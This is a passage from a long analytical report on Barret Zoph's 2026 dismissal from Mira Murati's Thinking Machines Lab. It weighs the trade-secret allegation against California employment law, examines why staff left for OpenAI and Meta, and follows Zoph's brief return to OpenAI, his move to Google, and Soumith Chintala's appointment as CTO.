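Other outlets stated the claim more strongly as they repeated it. Gizmodo kept the word "allegedly" but attributed the claim to "sources", in the plural. Heath wrote in Sources that WIRED had reported misconduct "including the sharing of confidential information with competitors", omitting that this was an allegation. eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* went furthest, saying that Zoph "was actually fired" after sources "revealed" that he had shared the information. The word "revealed" implies that the claim was true, which nobody had established. eWEEK also got the order wrong, because WIRED published the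 claim after the firing.

The reasons Murati gave her staff, as The Information reported them, included nothing about secrets. Both sources may have been describing the same complaint, and WIRED's source may have assumed that someone who talks to competitors also shares secrets with them. Or WIRED's source may have known about an accusation that Murati chose not to make in front of her staff. The first explanation needs fewer assumptions, but there is no way to be sure.

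Zoph's denial that the company had ever cited unethical conduct to him would cover an accusation of passing secrets.

The difference between talking to a rival and giving it secrets matters a great deal in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that stops someone from working in a lawful trade, including non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for a period after they leave. The few exceptions are mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add another for clauses that restrict an employee only narrowly. Since 2024, section 16600.5 has made non-compete clauses unenforceable in California even if the employee signed them in another state.

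Thinking Machines Lab therefore had little chance of keeping Zoph from joining OpenAI, even on the day he left. He was also free to look for the job while still employed at Thinking Machines, although an executive who is job-hunting still owes his employer loyalty. The California Supreme Court explained this duty in *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966). Glen, the president of a law-book publisher, had secretly arranged to join a competitor before resigning. The court accepted that executives may prepare to compete before they resign, but found that Glen had breached his duty to the company by helping the competitor recruit its staff with a list of employees and their salaries.

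Under section 3426.1 of California's Civil Code, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. At an AI company, the exact mix of data used to train an unreleased model could qualify, as could the results of expensive failed experiments, because a competitor who knew the results could avoid repeating the experiments. An employee's general skill does not qualify, and neither does anything the company has published.

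Suppose a researcher tells an interviewer at a rival laboratory that he has spent a year on reinforcement learning and thinks it works best with frequent, automatic scoring. He has revealed his opinions and experience, which he is entitled to take with him. If he also describes an unpublished scoring method that his employer spent months developing, he may have disclosed a trade secret. The same interview can include both, so nobody can tell whether he disclosed a secret just from knowing that the meeting took place.

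WIRED's source alleged that Zoph had shared "confidential" information, which could mean anything from a model's design to gossip about the company's finances. Information can be confidential without being a trade secret. For instance, a contract may forbid an employee to discuss a planned funding round even if a competitor couldn't use the news commercially.

The courts have also made it hard for companies to use trade-secret law as a substitute for a non-compete clause. Employers elsewhere have sometimes argued that a former employee could not do a similar job for a rival without using what he knew. A California appeals court rejected this argument, known as "inevitable disclosure", in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act bars judges from keeping someone out of a job merely because of what they know. An employer needs evidence that someone took, used or disclosed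 its secrets, or is threatening to.

AI companies have often gone to court over alleged trade secret theft in 2026. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, from October, cites lawyers who attribute the suits to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protections for AI technology. In July, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging a coordinated scheme to take confidential information, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*.

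Trade secret cases are not easy to win. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, which had hired some of its former staff. In June a federal judge in California dismissed the case and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the case was dismissed because xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from those employees. Thinking Machines Lab would face the same difficulty if it sued OpenAI. A claim against Zoph himself would be simpler in one respect, because disclosing a secret without permission can be unlawful even if the recipient never uses it.

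As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported such a lawsuit or any finding against Zoph by a court or regulator. When Google hired him in August, 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) attributed his departure from Thinking Machines Lab to a disagreement with Murati and did not mention a lawsuit or the allegation about secrets.

The absence of a public lawsuit counts somewhat in Zoph's favour, since a company with good evidence that its chief technology officer had given secrets to competitors would have a strong reason to sue. But a young company trying to raise money may not want a public fight with OpenAI, and the two sides could have settled privately or gone to arbitration, where proceedings are usually confidential. Thinking Machines Lab could also still bring a claim based on what it knew in January 2026 as late as January 2029, because California and federal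 law both give a company three years from when it discovers the theft of a trade secret, or should have discovered it. Zoph has less time to sue over statements he considers defamatory. California's limit is generally one year, which for the first reports runs out in mid-January 2027.

Thinking Machines Lab probably has some of the evidence that would settle the question. Its computer logs may show which files Zoph opened, copied or sent in his last months there. His messages to OpenAI and Meta would show what he told them in writing, and people who spoke to him could testify about the rest. WIRED's source could narrow the question considerably by specifying what the information was and which competitor received it, neither of which is public.

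## Why other staff left

Murati fired only Zoph on 14 January, but four other people left that week and more left in the following months. By mid-May 2026, 13 of the company's 42 founding team members had gone, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026), which drew on LinkedIn profiles and four sources. Seven went to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. The company launched with about 30 people, so the 42 probably include some who joined soon afterwards.

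Zoph's dismissal can't explain all the departures, since Tulloch left three months before it and most of the 13 did not go to OpenAI. Reporters and their sources have suggested that staff disagreed with the company's direction, wanted better pay, or needed more computing power than a young company could get. One source suspected OpenAI of trying to damage a competitor's fundraising.

### Disagreement over direction

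In WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, published the day after the firing, an unnamed person familiar with the matter objected to the idea that the departures were wholly about Zoph. They were "part of a long discussion" at the company, this person said, and there had been "misalignment on what the company wanted to build". (The word here means disagreement among colleagues. It has nothing to do with AI alignment.)

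WIRED's source did not say who disagreed with whom, but *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines keep Valley on edge* describes Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz as deeply unhappy that the company lagged behind OpenAI and others in releasing products and was struggling to raise money. They had urged Murati to make a deal with a larger company. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines Lab, and Murati had grown closer to the chief executive of Anthropic, but neither led to a deal.

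The three men seem to have thought that the company was falling behind on its own and needed a bigger partner. Moving to OpenAI gave them some of what a sale might have given everyone at the company, such as a large laboratory's money and customers.

Heath reported another possible grievance in Sources that week. People close to the company told him it had no clear product or business strategy, and he added that it had not been training a foundation model. This could matter a lot to a researcher, because someone who fine-tunes an existing model can change how it behaves but has to accept most of its makers' decisions, including its size, its design and the text it first learned from. Zoph had made his name at Google by working on those decisions. He may have missed that work, though no report quotes him saying so.

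But the company did plan to build its own models. In the summer of 2025, Murati said it was "building multimodal AI that works with how you naturally interact with the world" (Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*). Multimodal systems handle sound and images as well as text. The Decoder reported in January that the company planned to release its own models later in the year, and in May the company announced one that could hold a spoken conversation and handle interruptions. Employees who knew about this work may have objected to how long it was taking rather than to the goal.

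The first product was also quite different from what Murati had described. Tinker let experts fine-tune other companies' models. In Puck's *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026), one source close to the company dismissed it as a "me too" product, released mainly to remind people that the company still existed. The criticism is unfair, since early users liked Tinker, but it suggests how the product looked to someone who had expected a rival to ChatGPT.

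Some evidence counts against this explanation. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the company's staff told Kahn and Goldman that people had been frustrated by the unclear product direction, but that these issues "have been resolved more recently". If so, it is a little odd that people resigned over them in January. Murati may have settled the question in a way that the people who left disliked, or the researcher may have been wrong. In May, Puck found people who were still unsure whether the company had a plan, although a secretive company can look aimless to those who aren't told what it is doing.

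There is fairly strong evidence of a disagreement over the company's direction for Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, because separate reports describe it and one says what it was about. There is much less evidence for the rest of the 13.

### Pay and vesting

The former researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and said some people "are being offered insane packages to return to OpenAI". The researcher was passing on what employees had said and gave no amounts.

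Business Insider later reported, citing a person who had left the company, that some founding members had received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and shares over several years. The person said, "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down." Less senior staff also had tempting offers. Sam Agre, who runs a recruiting firm, said it was so hard to get their attention that he had begun putting "$1.5 million" in cash "and up" in the subject lines of his messages. Thinking Machines Lab was advertising salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers.

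Like most start-ups, Thinking Machines Lab gave employees equity as well as a salary. The equity vested, meaning that employees earned their stake in the company gradually. The stake could make them very rich if the company did well, but they couldn't easily sell it in the meantime. Kahn and Goldman note that Google and Meta, whose shares trade on the stock market, had offered some researchers stock that vested unusually fast, so they could sell it within months. OpenAI had no listed shares in January 2026, but it had talked about listing within a year or two. By May, Puck was describing it as about to go public.

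An example with invented numbers shows why a researcher might prefer a safer offer. Suppose a start-up worth $12 billion has promised a researcher 0.1% of its shares over four years. After one year, the researcher owns a quarter of those shares, worth $3 million on paper. Staying three more years would earn the other $9 million in shares, plus a salary of $400,000 a year. An established company offers $3 million a year for the same three years, in cash and in shares that are easy to sell. The start-up has a one in four chance of becoming four times as valuable, and otherwise fails completely. The totals below ignore tax, the cost of buying the shares and any new shares that the start-up issues.

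| Outcome for the start-up (invented) | Researcher's total after staying | Researcher's total after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Fails (three chances in four) | $1.2 million | $9 million |
| Grows to $48 billion (one chance in four) | $49.2 million | $21 million |
| Average, weighted by chance | $13.2 million | $12 million |

Staying pays slightly more on average, but three times out of four, the researcher who stays ends up with less than a seventh of what leaving would have paid. Most people with only one career and bills to pay would take that risk seriously. The researcher who leaves also keeps the $3 million in shares from the first year, and so still gains something if the start-up succeeds.

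Start-ups commonly use a "one-year cliff", under which an employee earns no shares until the first anniversary of joining and then gets the first year's worth at once. In the example, a researcher who leaves after eleven months loses $3 million on paper. Three people familiar with the matter told Business Insider that this anniversary, which many of the founding employees reached in early 2026, was a natural moment for them to consider other offers.

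The spring departures fit a one-year vesting cliff better than the January ones do. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left eleven months after the company's public launch, so if their vesting began at the launch, they left just before the cliff. It may have begun earlier, because Murati founded the company in late 2024, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Founders also often have different terms from employees, and none of the three has published his.

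Axios adds that some researchers expect AI to take over more of the work of building AI, and worry that their own skills will then be worth less. They therefore have good reason to take a large offer now instead of waiting several years for a start-up's shares to pay off.

Murati's managers apparently saw a problem with pay. In March the company advertised for someone to design a new equity system and help "attract and retain highly sought-after talent". The advertisement is only modest evidence of a problem, because companies also do this as they grow.

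### Meta's offers

Money alone does not seem to explain the departures, since everyone Zuckerberg tried to recruit from the company in the summer of 2025 turned him down. He approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees after Murati rejected his offer to buy it, according to Jin and Hagey. His main target was Tulloch. People who knew about the offer told the two reporters that its total value could reach $1.5 billion, spread over six years or more.

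Meta disputed the $1.5 billion figure. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the value of any package depended on the share price rising. His point about the share price doesn't quite contradict the report, which said the total assumed top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Nobody has published the terms, so the figure is best treated as a disputed upper limit.

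Jin and Hagey attributed such refusals partly to loyalty. They wrote that quite a few AI researchers were devoted to particular leaders, and most of Murati's first employees had followed her from OpenAI.

On 10 October, Tulloch told his colleagues that he was going to Meta after all. Ha (2025) reported in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch heads to Meta* that a company spokesperson said he had decided "to pursue a different path for personal reasons". This explanation is vague, and it is not known whether Meta had raised its offer since the summer.

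By May 2026, Meta had hired seven members of the founding team, including Tulloch, and OpenAI had hired five. Meta's hires included Joshua Gross, an engineer who had helped build Tinker and wrote that he "had a blast" doing so. The Next Web (2026) reported that Devendra Chaplot left for xAI in March.

Meta was offering enormous sums throughout, so something else must have changed between the summer and the spring. By spring, employees had begun to earn their first shares, which they could keep if they left. Tulloch, Zoph and Metz had left, and the company was struggling to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. The comparison is rough, because Meta may have approached different people or improved its terms, but it suggests that high pay alone was not enough to draw away people who were happy where they were.

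Some of the people who left thought Thinking Machines Lab's direction was unclear, but many well-informed people still joined. TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* put the company's staff at around 140 in April, up from roughly 100 in January. TechCrunch also looked through LinkedIn profiles and found that the company had hired more people from Meta than from any other employer. They included Kenny Yu, who came from TBD Lab, the small group inside Meta where Tulloch worked. Carina Hong, who runs the AI company Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines Lab tried harder than anyone else to hire her researchers.

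By September 2026, Tulloch was leaving Meta after about eleven months, according to Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. He had waited until Meta launched its new models and its assistant, Muse, and his reasons for leaving were unclear. If his package ran for six years, he presumably gave up most of it, which suggests that money was not his only motive.

### Computing power

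Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of specialised chips, which researchers need to train models and test their ideas, may have been a significant factor in the departures. Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI laboratories use and gives priority to its biggest customers. A start-up has less to spend and less influence over suppliers, so it may have to wait for chips that a larger competitor gets at once.

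But a company with few customers needs far fewer chips. Large labs have to use chips to run their models for users, and their researchers often complain that too few are left for research.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large laboratory has 200,000 chips and needs 150,000 to serve customers. That leaves 50,000 for its 1,000 researchers, an average of 50 each. A start-up with 5,000 chips, 50 researchers and no customers can give each researcher 100. Someone who runs many small experiments would be better off at the start-up, but someone who wants to train a very large model would be better off at the laboratory, which could use up to 50,000 chips on a single job, compared with 5,000 at the start-up. A lack of chips would therefore have bothered people who wanted to train a foundation model much more than people studying how to fine-tune one.

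The number of chips Thinking Machines Lab had in January is not public, and none of the staff who left has publicly cited access to computing power as a reason. Axios reports that top researchers say they care deeply about such access, but that remark is about the industry in general.

Thinking Machines had secured more computing power by April through a partnership with Nvidia and a multibillion-dollar cloud deal with Google that included Nvidia's GB300 chips, TechCrunch reported. These deals probably came too late to influence anyone who left in the winter, and new chips can take months to arrive. A shortage of computing power is still a plausible secondary reason for leaving, but the evidence for it is weaker than for pay or the company's direction.

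### Whether OpenAI meant to damage the fundraising

The former researcher who spoke of "insane packages" also suggested that Simo had seen a chance to hinder Thinking Machines Lab's fundraising by hiring its best-known people. Kahn and Goldman present this as one possible explanation for why the three would report to her rather than to the head of research. They name no second source and don't indicate that the researcher had seen any plan or spoken to Simo. The contacts they mention were at Thinking Machines Lab.

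Murati was trying to raise money at the time, and investors dislike it when founding team members leave. Simo announced the hires within an hour of Murati's post. OpenAI also kept recruiting, and by the time *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines keep Valley on edge* appeared, about nine more of Thinking Machines' roughly 100 employees had joined OpenAI or received offers from it.

All of this would also make sense if OpenAI simply wanted to hire these people. It knew their work, and Simo had jobs for them on the product side. Zoph had been discussing a return with Altman since October and had also been talking to Meta, so OpenAI had an ordinary reason to act before a competitor did. Murati decided to fire Zoph that Wednesday, which OpenAI could hardly have arranged.

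Simo must have realised, as anyone in her position would, that the hires would hurt Murati with investors. But the researcher's suggestion would be supported only by evidence that OpenAI hired people in order to cause that harm. Good evidence would be messages in which OpenAI's managers discussed the funding round, or offers to people for whom they had no real work, but neither has come to light. The hires did not end Murati's attempts to raise money. Later in 2026 her company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026).

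### Loyalty to Zoph

Metz and Schoenholz resigned during the meeting about Zoph's firing and then went to work under him. Other researchers may also have been loyal to Zoph, since many at the company came from OpenAI's post-training team, which he used to run. The people Murati had recruited were probably divided in their loyalties between her and Zoph, but this would not have mattered until the two fell out.

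Loyalty helps explain why people left together, but it explains less about why they wanted to leave. Metz and Schoenholz had their own complaints about the company's direction and, if Simo was right, had been considering a move to OpenAI for weeks, so they might have left even if Murati had kept Zoph.

Metz's next move also suggests that his loyalty had limits. Zoph left OpenAI in June and joined Google in August. Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs that same month, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). If his main aim had been to follow Zoph, he would presumably have tried to go to Google. He may still have acted out of loyalty in January, since people can stand by a colleague in a crisis without following him to every later job.

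### Which explanations fit together

Pay and disagreements over direction could both explain the departures, because the value of a start-up's shares depends on its prospects. In the invented example above, the researcher gave the start-up a one in four chance of success. If months of argument about what to build lowered that estimate to one in ten, staying would be worth $6 million on average and leaving $10.2 million, even though neither company had changed its offer. People could therefore have disagreed about the company's future, as WIRED's source said, and still have left for money, as the former researcher said. A shortage of chips would have the same effect if it made success look less likely.

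Pay and direction could explain why people accepted OpenAI's offers even if the suspicion about why OpenAI made them is correct.

Different people probably left for different reasons. Reports suggest that Metz and Schoenholz left because they were unhappy with the company's direction and close to Zoph, and OpenAI no doubt paid them well too. For those who went to Meta in the spring, the best-supported reasons are pay and the one-year vesting cliff.

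Weng, who left in late July, said that the co-founder's role was harming her health and that she wanted a narrower job. Soon afterwards Axios, citing The Information, wrote that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. The move could be consistent with her stated reason, since a research job at a large laboratory may well be less stressful than helping to run a start-up that had lost three of its other founders.

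## What OpenAI gained and how long Zoph stayed

In January 2026, OpenAI seemed to have gained a lot from the dispute. Kahn and Goldman called the rehiring a "hiring coup". Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had all worked at OpenAI before, so they already knew many of its staff and methods. But Zoph left again in June. In the last week of August, he announced a move to Google and Metz started at Meta.

### Jerry Tworek and OpenAI's rivals

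The hires looked even better because OpenAI had just lost Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research. Tworek joined in 2019, when the company had around 30 employees, and led the development of o1. He left in early January. He told his team that he wanted to "explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

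WIRED's sources said Jerry Tworek left after OpenAI sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute over research direction, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving, sources say*.

Tworek later said in a podcast interview that he wanted to do risky fundamental research, and that this was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first. He also argued that Google had caught up because OpenAI had stumbled, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He had reportedly just lost an argument at OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, but other employees described a similar shift in priorities. TechBriefly (2026) summarises a Financial Times report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT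 and that senior staff had left as it did so.

The returning researchers could have made up for some of this loss. Metz had worked on o1, and Zoph knew reinforcement learning well, which training reasoning models relies on heavily. But Simo put all three on the product side, so they did not take over Tworek's work. If Tworek was right about OpenAI's priorities, Simo's decision was another example of what he had complained about.

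### Why the three reported to Simo

Kahn and Goldman offered two possible reasons why the three would work under Simo rather than Mark Chen, the head of research. The three may have wanted to build products and do more applied research than they could at Thinking Machines Lab. Or, as a former OpenAI researcher suspected, Simo may have seized a chance to disrupt a competitor's fundraising.

A simpler explanation emerged about a week later, when Simo told staff in another memo that Zoph would lead OpenAI's effort to sell AI products to businesses, according to Fortune (2026), which cited The Information. The appointment was part of a wider reorganisation. Aigazine, a small news site, says OpenAI put a general manager in charge of each of its main product lines: ChatGPT, business products, the coding tool Codex and advertising. OpenAI hoped this would "shorten the research-to-product loop",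 meaning the time it takes for research improvements to reach customers.

A researcher could be useful in that role. If a law firm complained that OpenAI's model invents court cases, a manager with a sales background would have to ask the researchers and wait for their answer. Someone who has run post-training could judge whether more training is likely to fix the problem and roughly how long it would take, and decide what to promise the customer.

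Simo probably started planning the reorganisation before 14 January, since she announced it so soon afterwards. If so, she already had a job in mind for Zoph, and it naturally reported to her. This explains less about Metz and Schoenholz, because OpenAI did not announce product jobs for them. They may have wanted to keep working with Zoph.

### The business job

Zoph's new job was much more commercial than his old one, and sources describe it in different ways. Field (2026), in The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, calls him the "head of enterprise AI sales". 机器之心 gives his title as vice president and general manager of the enterprise business. Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) says he sold Codex to businesses, which could have been part of the job.

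The Reuters report *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, gives Zoph's OpenAI title as vice president of research, which probably refers to the post he held until 2024. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026* calls that post "vice president of post-training inference".

"General manager" is probably the most accurate description of Zoph's 2026 job. It matches the new structure, and OpenAI already had a senior sales executive, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser. She had been chief executive of Slack and, OpenAI said when it hired her, had spent more than a decade building and leading sales teams at Salesforce. Zoph had no comparable experience. According to Aigazine, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had stopped running the product and engineering work for business customers day to day. Zoph most likely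 took over that work.

The work might have been divided like this for a hypothetical bank that wants an assistant to answer employees' questions using the bank's own documents. Dresser's staff would find the bank and negotiate the price and contract. The bank would insist that the assistant never reveal a confidential file to an employee without permission to open it. A general manager would have to decide whether OpenAI should build that control, which engineers should work on it and when customers could have it.

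OpenAI had strong reasons to care about these customers. *Barret Zoph to lead OpenAI’s aggressive commercial pivot* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that its share of business use had almost halved since 2023 while Anthropic's had grown. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors pay more for income they can predict. Businesses often sign contracts for a year or longer and pay for many employees at once, while a consumer can cancel a ChatGPT subscription after a month or use the free version. Field writes that in the months before June, OpenAI had promised to give up "side quests" and focus on products that brought in money, especially those for businesses and programmers.

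It is less obvious that a researcher was the right person to win these customers back. In *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Enterprise War, OpenAI Ad Prices, Synthesia’s $4B Valuation* (2026), a late-January video programme from The Information, the reporter Kevin McLaughlin discussed why branding was still OpenAI's biggest hurdle in taking business from Anthropic. Zoph could help improve the products, but he had no particular qualifications for changing how companies saw the brand. OpenAI later hired people who had them. Haranas (2026) reported in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* that by 10 June the company's recruits included the chief marketing officer of ServiceNow and the head of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes.

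### The second departure from OpenAI

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI confirmed to The Verge that Zoph was leaving, just over five months after Simo welcomed him back. He posted a goodbye message in the company's Slack and did not immediately respond to Field's request for comment. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a public reason. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* noted that OpenAI had not named a successor.

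Zoph's manager, Simo, began a medical leave in early April that she expected to last several weeks, and other executives took on her responsibilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Later that month, about three months after Zoph took the job, Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for OpenAI's business applications, announced that he was leaving. Quartz (2026) reported his exit along with those of Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, and Bill Peebles, who had overseen the video app Sora.

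These changes may have made the job harder or less attractive, but no one has reported that they, or the allegations from Thinking Machines Lab, caused him to leave. Several articles about his exit repeated the allegations, but WinBuzzer describes them as background, not as a proven reason. In January, Simo had dismissed the charge of unethical conduct.

The timing was awkward for OpenAI. On 8 June it had confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document in which an American company discloses its finances and risks before selling shares to the public, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). Eleven days later, it confirmed that the head of one of its most important sources of growth was leaving. OpenAI had not set a date for the listing, which Fortune (2026) thought likely to come in 2027, so it still had time to find a replacement.

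Noam Shazeer, who had worked with Zoph on the trillion-parameter model at Google, announced that week that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion for Shazeer and part of his team at Character.AI. The deal was an acqui-hire, in which a company pays mainly to obtain another company's staff.

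### The return to Google

Zoph announced on 26 August that he was joining Google DeepMind. Reuters reported that he would be a vice president of research there. He had started his AI career in a residency programme at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023. According to 机器之心, he wrote in his post on X that he would focus on reinforcement learning and post-training, and that Google had everything it needed for lasting success in AI. Shopifreaks reported that he would work on Gemini, Google's main family of models.

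This job was similar to the one he had done at OpenAI before 2024, and very different from selling software to banks. He announced it two months after leaving OpenAI, so it is unclear whether he left to join Google or only started looking afterwards.

Google was reorganising too. Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive three weeks earlier, and some teams were moving from DeepMind into the rest of Google. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* presents Zoph's appointment as an attempt to hold the research side together while Google shifted its attention to products. That is possible, but the article describes his work as mostly neural architecture search and large-scale training, which leaves out the post-training he did at OpenAI. Google could equally have hired him for that experience, to help with the shift to products.

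### Metz, Schoenholz and the later arrivals

Metz left OpenAI around the time of Zoph's announcement, after about seven months back at the company. According to Fried, Metz was starting at Meta's Superintelligence Labs in the week of 24 August and would report to Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work.

OpenAI has said very little about what the others did. No outlet appears to have reported what Metz or Schoenholz worked on after January, or who managed them once Zoph left. Lia Guy, the researcher who followed them from Thinking Machines Lab, has received even less coverage.

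| Person | Known role at OpenAI in 2026 | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Led the business product line | Announced move to Google DeepMind in August |
| Luke Metz | Reported to Zoph at first; work not public | Joined Meta in August |
| Sam Schoenholz | Reported to Zoph at first; work not public | No reported departure |
| Lia Guy | Not public | No reported departure |

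Schoenholz and Guy may well still be at OpenAI, but the lack of news is only weak evidence, because researchers can change jobs without the press coverage that founders get. Little is known about the other members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team who had gone to OpenAI by May. Weng's reported return in the summer was a separate gain for OpenAI.

### Judging the hire

Five months was probably too short for Zoph to achieve much as a general manager. Large companies often take months to test a product and approve a contract, so some of the sales he influenced would have closed only after he left. OpenAI has not published figures that separate his contribution from anyone else's. His work may have been good, but OpenAI had wanted someone to lead its business products up to the listing, and he left before then.

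Zoph's next job is the best clue to why he left. He had reportedly asked Murati for more power to make decisions, and OpenAI then put him in charge of a whole product line, but he left within half a year for a research job at Google. Most likely, the business role didn't suit him or he missed research. This is still a guess, since Google would naturally have wanted him for the work he was known for, whatever his reasons for leaving.

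Short stays were also common on the business side of OpenAI that year. Dresser announced in August that she was leaving after less than a year as chief revenue officer, a period in which OpenAI had also asked her to fill in for Lightcap and Simo. Dali Rajic, the president of the security company Wiz, replaced her, which Fortune counted as the fifth change among OpenAI's top executives in a year. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, was taking on more responsibility for running the company. Because an experienced sales executive like Dresser also left within a year, Zoph's early exit is weaker evidence of a problem with him personally.

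Zoph's exit also doesn't show that Simo was wrong to trust him in January. Google appointed him to a senior post seven months after the press first reported the allegations, so a second large employer evidently did not consider them disqualifying. Google has not said what it looked into, however, so its decision doesn't establish what happened at Thinking Machines Lab.

Whether OpenAI got good value depends partly on what it paid, which is not public, and on what would have happened if it had not hired them. Zoph had been talking to Meta before he returned, so he might otherwise have joined a competitor in January. Hiring him delayed that by a few months, and OpenAI may have kept Schoenholz for longer. This was a fairly small gain for a company that needed researchers to replace people like Tworek. By September, two of the three people Simo had announced were working for OpenAI's largest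 rivals.

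## Soumith Chintala as chief technology officer and what the company then released

Murati replaced Zoph as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, a recently hired engineer who had spent most of his career on PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers use to build neural networks. Six months later Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first foundation model, and announced three more by the end of November.

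### Chintala and PyTorch

Chintala studied at the Vellore Institute of Technology in India and left Meta on 17 November 2025, according to New India Abroad's *Indian American AI pioneer Soumith Chintala to leave Meta*. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) wrote that he had worked at Meta for eleven years and led PyTorch for almost eight. He also thanked Andrew Tulloch, his mentor when he first arrived, and was delighted that Tulloch was back at Meta. Tulloch had just left Thinking Machines Lab, so the two men swapped employers within about six weeks.

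PyTorch is a free code library that Chintala and three others first released in 2016. A neural network learns by making a prediction, measuring the error and adjusting its parameters to reduce that error. Suppose a network has a single parameter, currently 2, and predicts by multiplying its input by that number. For an input of 3 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9. PyTorch calculates how the squared error would change if the parameter changed, which in this case shows that raising the parameter would reduce the error. Raising it slightly, to 2.18, changes the prediction to 6.54 and reduces the squared error from 9 to about 6.

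A large model has billions of parameters, and working out by hand how to adjust them for every new design would be impractical. With PyTorch, a researcher writes only the code for the prediction and the error, and the software works out the adjustments and runs the calculations on specialised chips. Chintala put PyTorch's share of AI work at over 90%. The figure is his own, but few people in the field would dispute that most of them use it.

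Zoph specialised in post-training. If a chatbot keeps inventing references, a post-training team collects better examples or changes which answers it rewards. A PyTorch engineer worries more about training runs that crash or leave half the chips idle. The two jobs overlap, because reinforcement learning on a large model involves both kinds of work, and Chintala had also done research on image generation and on programs that play StarCraft. But he had much more experience than Zoph of building tools for people outside the company. Tinker is such a tool, since its "forward_backward" function performs the calculation in the example above on the company's machines.

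### Why Murati may have chosen him

Murati praised Chintala when she appointed him but did not explain the choice. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* notes that the company made no other public comment. The appointment might mark a turn towards tools and infrastructure, or it may have been a hurried replacement meant to steady a company that had just lost its chief technology officer.

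Chintala's career supports the first reading, and so does the business he joined. Veeravalli describes Thinking Machines Lab as trying to build a layer of infrastructure between the people who develop models and the chips they run on. But the plan predated Chintala's appointment. The company released Tinker in October 2025, before he arrived, and had already complained on its website that summer that AI systems were hard to customise. It also continued to make models in the months after his appointment.

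The timing is the main evidence that Chintala's appointment was hasty. Murati named him in the same short post that announced Zoph's exit, two days after the tense meeting with Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Chintala's farewell to Meta also suggests that he didn't expect to become an executive. He wrote, "I needed to do something small again," and said he did not yet fully understand his next job.

Murati probably needed someone quickly and was lucky to have Chintala, who suited the company's existing plans. Schulman was already chief scientist, so the company had a senior person in charge of research, and it made some sense to pair him with an engineer who had run a project with hundreds of contributors. Chintala was also famous enough to reassure employees and investors.

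### Tinker and the interaction models

The company kept adding to Tinker. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, by January 2026 customers could fine-tune models that take images as well as text, and they paid by the token (a word or part of a word).

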